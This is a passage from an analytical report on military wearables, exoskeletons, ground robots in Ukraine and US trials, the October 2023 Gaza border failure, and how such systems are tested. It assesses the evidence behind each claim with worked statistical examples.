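5. Authorised personnel see the results on a screen. The soldier might get an icon in a headset, or a vibration when looking or listening is impractical.

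The battery limits all of this. The project aims for the system to run for more than 48 hours without recharging, in temperatures from −15 to 55 degrees Celsius. Bozzi, Celidonio and colleagues (2026), in *The CAPSARII Approach to Cyber-Secure Wearable, Ultra-Low-Power Networked Sensors for Soldier Health*, point out that each extra sensor needs power both to process its data and to transmit it.

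Suppose a device has a 1.1 watt-hour battery, about the size of a smartwatch's. Its sensors and processor use 5 milliwatts, and its radio uses another 60 while transmitting. The battery lasts 17 hours if the radio transmits constantly, but more than five days if it transmits 5% of the time. The device therefore has to analyse the readings itself and transmit mainly when something is wrong. Like other nodes, it also has to send an occasional status message, because otherwise a medic who received nothing could not tell whether the soldier was healthy or the battery was flat.

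Much of CAPSARII is still a plan. Bozzi and colleagues found no existing radio standard that clearly suits a squad whose members each wear several sensors and keep moving apart. They also found no suitable standard for checking signal quality, and want to develop one that covers sensors that have been repeatedly washed and bent.

They first tested software on a public dataset instead of data from their own hardware. The dataset contained wristband recordings from 36 people, but the recordings from three of them were unusable. The participants did mental arithmetic or argued for an opinion and then for its opposite, with rests in between. The best program, which combines many small decision trees, told stress from rest correctly 90% of the time. It found 93.5% of the stressful periods, and 90.5% of its stress alerts were right.

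These results are weak evidence of how well the program would work on soldiers. Each round tested it on only about three people. Telling arithmetic from rest is also easier than telling fear from a steep climb, because fear and climbing both make the heart race. Stress was common in the data, and the published figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 15% of the rest periods as stressful. At that rate, if only one period in 20 were stressful, about three out of four alerts would be false.

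### Heat strain and wounds

Heat monitoring has better field evidence. Heatstroke can kill a fit soldier on a training march, but measuring core body temperature directly requires a rectal probe or a swallowed sensor. Software can instead estimate it from changes in heart rate over time. In *Estimation of human core temperature from sequential heart rate observations*, Buller and colleagues (2013) developed such a method with data from a 24-hour military exercise. In a test on 83 other people, 95% of the estimates were within 0.63 degrees of the measured temperature.

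An error of that size matters when the gap between hard exercise and danger is only a degree or two. In a later study, *Gait instability and estimated core temperature predict exertional heat stroke* (2022), Buller and colleagues added a second sign, an unsteady walk, detected with a motion sensor on the chest. They collected 3,422 recordings from 1,806 people on timed runs and loaded marches. Six soldiers suffered heatstroke. The combined method flagged all six at least three and a half minutes before they collapsed, but it also flagged 209 recordings in which nobody had noticed heat illness.

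The false alarm rate was thus 6.1% per recording, and about 35 out of 36 alerts were false. This is acceptable on a training march, where an instructor can stop a soldier and check, but a commander in combat may be unable to stop anyone. Catching all six heatstrokes also doesn't establish that the method rarely misses them, because one that caught only 70% of heatstrokes would still catch all six about 12% of the time.

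Sensors for the wounded are at an earlier stage. In May 2026, the US Army tried devices from six companies, chosen from 198 submissions, during an exercise in Poland. Medics attached the sensors to casualties in a simulated disaster to see whether the devices helped them identify internal bleeding and decide whom to treat first (Hepburn, *Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine*). If the casualties were healthy volunteers, as is usual in exercises, the trial could show whether medics can use the devices under pressure, but not how often the sensors miss real bleeding.

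### Exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a frame or suit that supports the body's movements. A passive one has no motor, but may use springs that store energy in one part of a step and return it in another, or a rigid frame that transfers some of a backpack's weight to the ground. A powered one has battery-driven motors and uses sensors to time when they push or pull. It can add energy to the wearer's movements, but it weighs more and its battery eventually runs out.

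An exoskeleton's added weight can cancel its benefit. *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics during load carriage* (Gregorczyk and colleagues, 2010) reports a test in which nine US soldiers walked on a treadmill with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kilograms, with and without a prototype. They used 60% more oxygen per kilogram of body weight with the exoskeleton. It also made them lean forward and hit the ground harder with their heels.

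Softer suits have done better. *A biologically-inspired multi-joint soft exosuit that can reduce the energy cost of loaded walking* (Panizzolo and colleagues, 2016) tested a suit made largely of fabric, with motors that pull on cables at the hips and ankles. Seven people carrying 30% of their body weight used 14.2% less energy walking with the suit switched on than with it switched off. The saving was 7.3% against a more useful baseline, in which the load was reduced by the suit's own weight. The two results imply that wearing the suit with a flat battery would raise energy use by about 8%, roughly as much as the working suit saves.

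Both trials took place on treadmills, so they don't show what happens when a soldier wearing an exoskeleton has to crawl, climb through a window or throw off a backpack under fire. Neither trial measured injuries, which would require following soldiers with and without exoskeletons for months.

No army is known to issue exoskeletons to its infantry as standard combat equipment. The Russian state company Rostec has claimed that soldiers tried a passive model in Syria, and Chinese state media have shown border troops using exoskeletons to carry supplies in the mountains. Both accounts are promotional, and neither includes a comparison group. Supply depots and artillery positions are more promising places to start, because the lifting there is repetitive and a charger may be nearby.

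### What worn devices give away

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of the routes that its users had recorded. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map revealed military bases, even though it contained no names. Few local people in Syria or Afghanistan used Strava, so the soldiers' jogging routes stood out brightly and sometimes traced the outline of a base. That August, the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location functions on their devices in operational areas.

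In January 2025 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that crew members of France's nuclear-armed submarines had used the fitness app Strava to share their runs at the Île Longue naval base. When several of them stopped running at the same time and started again weeks later, the gap suggested when their submarine had been at sea.

Military devices do not have to publish anything, but an intruder could learn even more from them. Positions combined with heart rates would show where a unit is, when it sleeps and how tired it is.

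An enemy can also detect a device without reading its data, because encryption hides a message's contents but not the radio signal. Suppose a body sensor transmits with 1 milliwatt and an ordinary military radio with 5 watts, 5,000 times as much. In open air, a receiver that can detect the radio from 10 kilometres away could detect the sensor from about 140 metres. A small drone could get that close, though most listening posts could not. Bozzi and colleagues warn that devices which constantly signal to find one another may reveal soldiers' positions. Displays can also give off visible light. Some IVAS testers worried that the glow would show their position at long distances, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's HoloLens headsets are giving US Army testers nausea*.

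### Who may use a soldier's medical data

A medic needs to know a wounded soldier's pulse, and a commander has good reason to know if a pilot is about to fall asleep, but the same data could end a career. Bozzi and colleagues want pilots' vital signs to be available at every level of the chain of command during a mission, which would share them much more widely than telling a flight surgeon.

Privacy law gives armies a lot of freedom in how they use soldiers' health data. The main US health privacy rule lets doctors pass information about service members to their commanders if the mission requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection, but it doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security, so soldiers' protection depends largely on each country's own rules. Consent is a weak safeguard when a superior can order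 a soldier to wear the device.

CAPSARII plans to use federated learning, in which each country trains the software on its own soldiers' data and shares only the resulting changes to the software. This limits what other countries see, but it doesn't stop a soldier's own army from using a stress score in promotion decisions. An army could set separate rules for that, such as letting commanders see only a warning that someone needs rest, and deleting the detailed readings after the mission unless a doctor needs them. Such rules would also protect data quality, since a pilot who fears being grounded has a reason to wear the sensor loosely or leave it off.

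## Ground robots that carry, scout and evacuate

Ground robots, or uncrewed ground vehicles (UGVs), move on wheels, tracks or legs. Unlike an exoskeleton, which helps a soldier carry a load, a robot can carry the load without the soldier going along. Many of the robots at the front in Ukraine are low electric carts with a camera, a radio and a flat bed. A person usually drives them from a shelter some distance away.

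### The support jobs

Ground robots carry supplies on most of their missions. Small explosive drones attack so much of the traffic near the front that ordinary vehicles can hardly make supply runs there, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). This danger zone was 20 kilometres deep by the end of October 2025, according to UNN's *In October, our aerial unmanned systems hit 77,000 enemy targets* (2025). A robot driving at 8 kilometres an hour needs two and a half hours to cross it. If a drone hits the robot, the army loses the machine and its cargo but no driver.

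The same robot can bring a wounded soldier back. The soldier has to climb onto it, alone or with a comrade's help, and nobody rides along to stop bleeding. In November 2025 Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported that a robot with an armoured capsule had brought out a man who had spent 33 days wounded at a cut-off position, after six earlier attempts had failed. The drive took almost six hours, and the robot kept going after hitting a mine.

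Robots also scout ahead of the troops, lay sensors or mines, and clear obstacles. A robot that lays mines has to record exactly where each one is, or its own side may drive over them later. The case for using a robot is most obvious in clearing minefields, because engineers otherwise have to drive up to the mines under enemy fire.

These jobs need different amounts of autonomy. A supply robot travels the same route many times, so its software could record the route once and repeat it. A scout or mine-clearing robot has to cross ground that nobody on its side has driven before.

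### Why open ground is harder than the air or a road

The air 100 metres up is mostly empty, so a drone that drifts two metres off course usually comes to no harm. A ground robot that does the same may end up in a ditch. A self-driving car also has to steer precisely, but it can use lane markings, traffic rules and a detailed map. *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas* (Nieberg, 2026) includes the US Army's account of how people prepare such a map. Drivers steer the test vehicles by hand for the first few weeks and record approved routes around the base, which nobody can do behind enemy lines.

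Mike McGinty, who runs Digital Concepts Engineering, a company that sells robots to the British Army, told Business Insider that a road will still be there tomorrow, whereas a line across a field could be a hole, a log, a shadow or a person (relayed in JawaPos' *Robot Tempur Otonom Dikembangkan, Medan Perang Hadirkan Tantangan*, 2026). He expects someone to achieve full off-road autonomy eventually, but not his own company. His view of the difficulty is more credible because manufacturers rarely admit they don't expect to deliver a feature their customers want.

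The ground also changes. A field that supported a loaded robot in the morning may be too soft after an hour of rain, and a shell can leave a crater in a recorded route.

### How a robot drives itself

The best-known attempt to solve these problems is RACER (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started in 2021. It produced driving software that works on different vehicles if they have suitable sensors.

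The robot has to measure the ground ahead before choosing where to drive. Cameras record colour and texture, while lidar measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar gives the shape of an obstacle, but tall grass that a vehicle could push through can look like a rock in lidar data. Software has to use the camera image to tell them apart, and it is less accurate with plants or light that were missing from its training data.

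Ditches are harder to detect than rocks because they don't rise above the ground. If a sensor is h metres above the ground, and a ditch w metres wide begins d metres ahead, only the top hw/d metres of the far wall are in view. For a sensor 1.5 metres up and 22 metres from a ditch one metre wide, that is just 7 centimetres, which a tuft of grass can hide.

The distance at which the robot can recognise a ditch limits its speed. DARPA (2023) reported that research teams covered 246 miles (396 kilometres) in 24.6 hours of driving in an experiment in the Californian desert, an average of 16 kilometres an hour. If the software takes half a second to react and the vehicle brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 5.6 metres to stop from that speed. From 5.6 metres away, 27 centimetres of the ditch's far wall are in view. At 36 kilometres an hour the vehicle needs 22 metres to stop, so the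 software would have to recognise the ditch when only 7 centimetres of the wall are in view.

The robot also has to track its own position. The RACER vehicles build their own maps as they drive, without satellite navigation, according to Digi24's *Pentagonul testează roboți de război care vânează ținte în grup, fără GPS*. A common method is to count wheel rotations, measure acceleration and turning, and compare each lidar scan with the previous one. Small errors add up, for instance when the wheels spin in mud. If the error is 1% of the distance driven, the estimated position is off by 120 metres after 12 kilometres. The robot can still avoid a rock in front of it, because it has just measured where the rock is relative to itself, but if it reports the position of an enemy vehicle, that will be off by the same distance. Comparing the map with an aerial picture can correct the error, unless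 snow or shelling has changed the landscape.

To choose a path, the software typically divides the map into squares, gives each a score and looks for the route with the lowest total. Suppose a shortcut through long grass is 50 metres and the way around is 80 metres. The designers count a stuck robot as the equivalent of 2,000 metres of driving. If the software estimates a 1% risk of getting stuck in the grass, the shortcut scores 50 + 20 = 70 and the robot takes it. At 2%, the shortcut scores 90 and the robot goes around. The route therefore depends on whether the software can distinguish a 1% risk from a 2% risk. A smooth track will also get a low score unless someone adds the risk that the enemy has mined it or is watching it.

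The RACER software fills gaps in the map with predictions, as a driver assumes a road continues beyond the top of a hill. When something doesn't fit, the vehicle slows down. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), programme manager Stuart Young says that adapting the software to new terrain takes a day instead of weeks. The article also invites private investors to fund companies that grew out of the programme and gives no error rates.

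People are the most important things for a ground robot to detect, and among the hardest. A neural network can recognise someone walking across a field fairly easily, but someone lying in the grass under a camouflage net shows few of the features the network has learned. If the designers lower the detection threshold to catch such cases, the robot will also stop for bushes, perhaps under fire. Even a correct detection doesn't establish whether the person is an enemy, a comrade or a farmer. An enemy who knows that the robot stops for people could halt it by standing in front of it.

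### When the radio link fails

A robot's antenna is close to the ground, so hills, trees and buildings can block its signal even without jamming. Designers have to decide in advance what the robot should do when the signal is blocked.

| Behaviour | Where it works well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | Short interruptions, or places with people nearby | The robot stands in the open and may block the track |
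| Return along its own path | Scouting, or jamming that covers a small area | Supplies don't arrive, and the enemy may have mined the path since |
| Continue to the next waypoint | Supply runs on a familiar route, or bringing a casualty back | Nobody can steer around a new crater or a person that the software misses |

Designers can combine these, for instance by having the robot wait for a minute and then turn back. Russia's experience in Syria in 2018 shows why the waiting time matters. A researcher at a Russian defence ministry institute reported that operators of the Uran-9, an armed tracked robot, lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. With a one-minute rule, the robot would have carried on after the 17 short failures and turned back after the two long ones. The same researcher reported that the control link reached only 300 to 500 metres among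 buildings. The Uran-9 therefore performed poorly even without facing an enemy with modern jammers.

Returning is also difficult, because an enemy who jams the control link may jam satellite navigation at the same time. A robot that relies on satellites for its position then can't find its way back. To return, it needs its own map, which will contain the errors that built up on the way out.

ARX Robotics says its Gereon robot can follow waypoints, detect people, avoid collisions and stop for safety. David Roberts, who runs ARX's British business, told Business Insider that robots in Ukraine mostly use autonomy for limited functions such as following waypoints after they lose contact. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, offers funding for supply robots that can keep moving or return to base when communications fail.

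### Ukraine's figures for 2026

Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in October 2026, about 1,000 a day. It had counted 7,511 in January, 11,028 in April and 19,935 in July, according to Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026). The total for January to October is about 171,000. The ministry gave no separate figure for evacuations, but the Kyiv Independent describes the vast majority of missions as simple supply runs.

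The ministry says that the command program Delta recorded and verified every mission. This makes the count better evidence than a manufacturer's estimate, but units have a reason to record as many missions as they can, because each successful one earns them "e-points" that they can spend on equipment. If points depend more on the number of missions than on the weight delivered, a unit gains by splitting a load into two runs. Some of the growth could also come from units that already used robots and only later began to record their missions.

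Only successful missions earn points, so the count is a poor guide to how often robots fail. If one mission in four failed, 31,398 successes would mean nearly 42,000 attempts. The ministry didn't publish losses, a success rate or the cost of a robot with these figures.

In April 2026 President Zelensky ordered the supply of 50,000 ground robots, according to Ryan (2026), a retired Australian general who writes about the war. The order gives a rough idea of the losses Ukraine might be able to replace. If the robots arrived evenly over a year, the army would get about 4,200 a month. At October's rate of missions, it could then lose one robot for every seven or eight successful missions without its fleet shrinking. Actual losses may be higher or lower.

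Ground robots still carry little in total. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said they delivered almost 300,000 kilograms in October 2025, UNN reported. That is just under 10 tonnes a day for the entire front, or about one large lorry load. If each soldier needs 10 kilograms of food, water and ammunition a day, that would supply about 1,000 people. But those soldiers would mostly be in positions that lorries can't reach, and the monthly number of missions has more than quadrupled since January.

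Nearly all of this work still depends on human drivers. Roberts, who sells autonomy software and so benefits if armies think they need more of it, says most robots in Ukraine are remotely controlled. Others with no product to sell agree. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in Ukraine's Da Vinci Wolves Battalion, thinks ground robot autonomy is at an early stage. Military Times reported that two retired US soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, also found that most of Ukraine's robots were remotely operated or had only limited autonomy.

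If an average round trip lasted five hours, driving 1,000 missions a day by remote control would take more than 600 drivers working eight-hour shifts. Many trips are probably shorter, but an army that wants several times as many missions has a strong reason to automate the driving. Roberts expects that within one or two years commanders will be able to give a robot a destination and let it find the way, though he says no company has yet put this into operational use.

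### From Lyptsi to Operation Vivaldi

In December 2024 Ukraine's 13th National Guard Brigade, known as Khartiia, attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region with dozens of ground robots and small explosive drones. Some robots watched the Russian positions or cleared mines, while others fired machine guns. Writers often describe the attack as the first assault without infantry. Ryan points out that the robots still needed soldiers to operate them, though farther from the shooting.

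Ground robots played a larger role in Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian counteroffensive around the eastern town of Lyman, which Ukraine made public in September 2026. Heavy bomber drones carried ground robots and set them down beside and behind Russian positions, where the robots attacked drone crews. Other robots opened paths through obstacles, brought supplies or supported the infantry. The 3rd Corps, which led the operation, also set up ground-based radio beacons so that its aerial drones could keep flying when Russia jammed satellite navigation.

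Ryan lists many more uses from other sources, including deception, electronic warfare and blocking Russian supply routes. He sees the operation as part of the first generation of "Robotic Ground Combat". He emphasises that the robots worked with infantry and conventional equipment and did not replace them.

Much of this evidence comes from the 3rd Corps' own videos and posts. They show that its robots did these jobs at least once, but not how many got stuck on the way or whether the infantry would have advanced without robots. The corps had also reorganised its command before the offensive and struck Russian fuel pipelines and depots far behind the front, and either could explain part of its success.

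### Four robots at Fort Knox

In American trials, software does more of the driving. On 15 October 2026, four vehicles with RACER software searched for simulated enemies on a range at Fort Knox in Kentucky. US European Command had asked for the test to learn whether robots could find enemy forces ahead of its troops (Campbell and Slayton, 2026, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*).

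A simulated warning based on satellite images started the exercise. The operator gave the robots an area to search and marked a passable corridor on a grid, and the vehicles found their own way within it. One drove ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill it detected a possible target, stopped and sent the operator a picture cropped to show what it had found. Two other vehicles moved up to cover it. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 275 metres away, and the last vehicle came forward.

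In Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA's technical adviser, Jason Gregory, said that the robots moved, detected and tracked autonomously but "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger". The operator therefore chose the area and approved the strike, but the software selected what to show the operator, so an enemy it missed would not have appeared on screen.

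Digi24 describes the target as a closed box with a drone inside, but Okdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which draws on the US Army's report, places the box on the lead robot. Tom's Hardware also reports that three of the four vehicles carried drones, so Digi24 probably misunderstood the set-up.

The army called the demonstration the first complete test of the system, from satellite image to ground. Okdiario notes that nobody has published how many targets the robots found or missed, or how long the operator took to respond. The rocket hit was simulated, so it is not evidence of accuracy. The test shows that the parts can work together on a range the organisers had prepared, with about two dozen visitors watching. DARPA planned another test with soldiers for December 2026.

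Soldiers had already tried the software in a less scripted setting in November 2025, when a reconnaissance unit that plays the enemy in US Army exercises sent RACER vehicles on long-range scouting missions in the Californian desert. Young wants robots to replace human scouts who go 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory. DARPA published praise for the system from one of the sergeants but did not publish how many vehicles came back.

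### Laying sensors and clearing mines

During an exercise near Tan-Tan in Morocco from 3 to 14 October 2026, the US Army used a small four-wheeled robot called FireAnt to set up sensors that detect drones. In a release cited in *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors* (Trevithick, 2026), the army described the systems on trial as "semi-autonomous" and listed rough ground and electronic warfare among the test conditions.

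FireAnt carried six sensors on sloping rails along its sides. Each sensor slides off and lands upright on short legs, according to Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026). The robot lays sensors as aircraft did over Laos, but on a smaller scale.

The army hasn't disclosed how the sensors work or how far they reach. If their range were the 150 to 450 metres that Zvook states for its small-drone microphones, six placed side by side, with barely any overlap, would cover 1.8 to 5.4 kilometres. Most drones would then set off only one or two sensors, too few to locate them accurately, so FireAnt would have to place the sensors closer together or make several trips. The army has announced no plans to buy this version.

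Ground robots have been tested several times for clearing mines. In October 2025 the army's 36th Engineer Brigade used a heavy RACER vehicle in Texas with a line charge, a string of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield to set off or destroy mines and open a lane for troops. The vehicle drove across rough ground to the firing point with the 1,000-pound charge, according to Davis (2025), in *RACER Autonomy Enhances 36th Engineer Brigade Live-Fire Exercise*. The army's caption calls the vehicle "semi-autonomous", which is more cautious than DARPA's description of RACER vehicles crossing complex terrain without human intervention. The two descriptions can both be right, because breaching a minefield involves more than driving to it.

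In August 2026 the army tested a larger combination of machines at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. Project Sandhills 2.0 used autonomous trucks, breaching equipment, mine detectors and drone swarms on the same obstacle, and a person had to authorise a turret to fire at enemy drones. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (2026) concludes from the exercise that large numbers of expendable robots "could reduce Soldier risk" and speed up the clearing of obstacles. To confirm this, the army would have to compare breaches with and without the robots against an opponent who jams the links and shoots at the breaching force in both cases.

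In July 2026 the army selected four companies for its Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability programme. Their prototypes should be able to clear complex obstacles under fire while the operators are out of sight. The army plans to assess the results in early 2027.

### Legged robots

Legged robots can step over logs and climb stairs that stop a wheeled vehicle. DARPA and Boston Dynamics developed the Legged Squad Support System (LS3), a four-legged robot meant to carry about 180 kilograms for a squad over 20 miles in a day. US Marines took it on an exercise in Hawaii in 2014. It followed them through terrain their vehicles couldn't reach, but its petrol engine was so loud that it would have given away their position. The Marine Corps shelved it in 2015. A quieter electric robot from Boston Dynamics could carry far less.

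Armies have since looked for jobs in which legged robots carry less weight. In April 2026 US Army researchers presented a prototype detector for mines and other explosive hazards at Fort Belvoir in Virginia, which they had fitted to a robot dog, a military vehicle and an eight-wheeled carrier (U.S. Army's *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (2026)). A detector weighs much less than a squad's baggage, so the dog does not face the choice between a noisy engine and a short range that ended the LS3. The researchers have yet to show that the dog finds hazards more reliably than the wheeled carrier, which can carry a bigger battery.

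### From supply robot to weapon carrier

A supply robot has most of what an armed one needs: a chassis, a battery, a camera and a control link. A workshop can turn it into a weapon without changing the driving software. To add a gun, the workshop can bolt a mount to the cargo bed, brace it against the recoil, and install a sight and a channel for the firing command. Turning the robot into a bomb is even easier, because the cargo can be explosives and the robot only has to drive one way.

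Armies and manufacturers already make such changes. In the summer of 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry approved a strike version of a small robot called Zmiy Mini, Слово и дело reported. FireAnt moved from attack to support. The US Army tested it in Texas as an anti-tank robot in October 2025, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests FireAnt anti-tank ground robot* (2025), and a year later it was laying sensors in Morocco.

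Overland AI, one of the companies that grew out of RACER, is developing vehicles for several roles. SAE International's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype* (2025) describes how soldiers assessed its ULTRA vehicle for delivering supplies in the country of Georgia in July 2025. The company told Joint Base San Antonio (2025) that it was also developing versions for evacuating casualties and countering drones. At Fort Knox, its vehicles carried single-use attack drones made by Anduril, and a technician there said that soldiers could mount machine guns, drones or rockets on the vehicles.

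"Auxiliary" is a poor description of a robot that may carry water one day and a machine gun the next. The word doesn't reliably describe a mission either. Ukraine counts a robot that brings explosive drones to a forward crew as logistics in its figures, yet the crew can't attack without that delivery. A robot that scouts or lays sensors carries no weapon, but the position it reports may be all a gun crew needs to open fire.

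Evacuation raises the most serious problem. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects vehicles assigned exclusively to medical transport. The assignment can be temporary, but a robot carrying ammunition forward is not protected on that trip. If it brings back a wounded soldier an hour later, a drone pilot overhead sees the same cart on the same track, perhaps with a blanket over the load, and may not be able to tell that it is now carrying a casualty.

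## How reliable the whole chain is and how it is tested

If the seven stages of the sensor-to-effect loop fail independently and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole loop succeeds only 70% of the time (0.95⁷). For the whole loop to succeed 95% of the time, each stage would have to succeed 99.3% of the time.

Making one of these stages perfect raises the loop's success rate only from 70% to 74%. Improving a stage helps much more if it is far worse than the others. If six stages succeed 99% of the time and the seventh 60%, the loop succeeds 56% of the time. Raising the seventh stage to 90% brings the loop's success rate to 85%.

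Parts can also pass their own tests and still fail to work together. For example, a tracker may lose a drone because it needs a new position every second, while the radio meets its specification by delivering one every five seconds. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not match its performance in operations.

In practice the stages often fail together. Fog, for example, can disrupt detection, identification and assessment at the same time. The loop would succeed 95% of the time if all the failures coincided, and 65% if none did. A shared cause of failure therefore does no more harm to a chain of stages than separate failures would, but it can make backups useless by disabling them along with the main system.

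If two radio links are each down 5% of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.25% of the time. But if a fifth of each link's downtime comes from a shared power supply, both are down about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times as often. A third link on the same supply reduces this to 1.0%, and adding more links cannot bring it below that. Faulty software updates and jammers that cover every frequency in use limit the benefit of extra links in the same way.

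### The Gaza border on 7 October 2023

Israel's barrier along its 40-mile border with Gaza had radar, cameras, other sensors and remote-controlled guns. It cost $1.1 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters broke through it in 114 places. The Israeli army counted about 5,500 attackers, 3,889 rockets and 57 drones, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*.

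*Hamas and Hezbollah's drone warfare poses new threats to Israel's security* (Bohbot, 2024) describes how Hamas's attack began. Rockets came first, at 6:29 in the morning. Under their cover, small drones dropped explosives on the observation towers and remote-controlled guns, then on armoured vehicles near the border, and squads ran to the fence and blew holes in it. Hamas also attacked at least four communications towers in this opening phase, according to The New York Times' *How Hamas Attacked Israel's Communications Towers*. At one of them, a drone dropped an explosive on the generators at the base. A backup radio on such a tower would not help if it drew power from the same generators.

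Accounts differ on how much damage Hamas's drones did. A source told Israel Hayom that the group's suicide drones caused no significant damage, but an inquiry described by Israel National News found that drones disabled the army's observation systems. Both may be right, because the first account covers only drones that crash into their targets, and drones that drop explosives may have disabled the systems.

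At Nahal Oz, a base a few hundred metres from the border, the lookouts could still see enough to report the attack. Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* gives the timeline from the army's investigation:

| Time | What happened at Nahal Oz | What it meant for the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 6:31 | A lookout reported the first attackers before they breached the fence | Detection and identification worked |
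| 6:38 | A lookout reported a large breach about a kilometre away but couldn't reach a nearby outpost to request mortar fire | Location worked, communication failed |
| 6:42 | An officer gave all units a picture of enemy and Israeli positions | Aggregation worked |
| 6:46 | Two tank crews who had not been on standby joined the fight | Action began late |
| 7:08 | More than 40 attackers broke into the base | Action failed |
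| 7:41 | A drone carried out the first air strike | Help came 70 minutes after the first report |

The base had too few soldiers ready to act on the reports. It held 162 that morning, about half the weekday number, because the army let many go home at weekends. Only 91 had weapons, one guarded the gate, and the machine guns were locked in storage. The tank crews killed several attackers and then drove on towards the border, because they had learned in training to expect the enemy in Gaza. Fifty-three soldiers died at the base.

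The army had also misjudged earlier warnings. In 2022 it obtained a Hamas plan for an attack on a Saturday or a Jewish holiday, in which rockets would provide cover while drones and snipers disabled the cameras, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Lookouts later reported unusual movements near the border. The division's command received their reports but did not interpret the movements as preparations for an attack, Israel National News reported. The night before the attack, the division had signs of a threat but, to protect its sources, didn't pass them down to the battalions on the border. The regional command's worst-case scenario was an attack by about 70 people from two places, according to Ynet.

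Some equipment had failed before the attack. Only three of the region's five surveillance balloons were working, and a former surveillance soldier described broken cameras to a civilian commission (Sokol, *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training*). But better cameras would have given the defenders minutes at most, while reading the warnings correctly could have given them hours. The army and the security service Shin Bet said their intelligence failed because they had relied on technology at the expense of people.

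How much each cause contributed is still uncertain. Nahal Oz was only one base, and Ynet reported that a later review judged just nine of the army's 25 inquiries thorough and reliable. The review rated the inquiry into drones and other low-flying threats partial and the one into the night before the attack poor.

### What a test can prove

If a robot completes 30 supply runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be almost 10%. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, roughly 3/n. An army therefore needs 300 clean runs to claim a failure rate below 1%. If one run fails, it needs about 475 runs in total.

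The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble future missions. Three hundred runs by the same robot on the same dry track mostly repeat one test. To make the same claim for every combination of five kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and jamming on or off, the army would need 30 sets of 300 runs, or 9,000 runs.

Testers can do fewer test runs by using combinatorial testing, one of the methods listed in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Four factors with three settings each have 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen runs include every pair of settings from different factors. These runs can reveal a fault that appears only when two conditions coincide, such as rain and jamming, but nine runs are too few to establish that failures are rare.

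A simulator can do thousands of runs overnight, including ones too dangerous to try with people nearby, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the world. If the simulated mud gives a robot's wheels too much grip, the robot could complete 9,000 simulated runs without a failure and still get stuck in real mud.

### Why old results expire

A good test result may not apply on different terrain or against new enemy equipment. A radio sensor that detected every drone in a test will do badly once the enemy switches to drones controlled by fibre-optic cable.

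Software changes even faster. Retraining a neural network to correct one mistake can introduce others, so the old test results may not apply to the new version. Ten robots that each make two runs a day need 15 days to complete 300 runs. If the developer updates the software every two weeks, the tested version will be out of date before the test ends.

Developers can partly solve this with regression tests, which run the new version on recorded data and show where it does worse than the old one. These tests can run automatically after each update, and soldiers then need to repeat only the field trials that the change affects. But the tests can't show how the software will respond to situations missing from the recordings.

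### The Pentagon's test office

Armies usually test in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in conditions meant to resemble war. The US military services run their own operational tests, but a service that has spent billions on a weapon has reason to want it to pass. DOT&E, the office that reported on the IVAS headset, therefore reviews the plans and results of major programmes and reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

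Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests, according to a letter from members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 20 were vacant, to 30, and later rose to 45, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the land warfare team shrank from 19 posts to four and had only five in January 2026. The cyber team, which originally had ten posts, fell to five and recovered to nine. The office also closed a directorate for networked, space and missile defence systems, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks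 outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports, although it set up new cyber and space units.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Military Times reported gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, a serious weakness when the systems under test depend on radio links.

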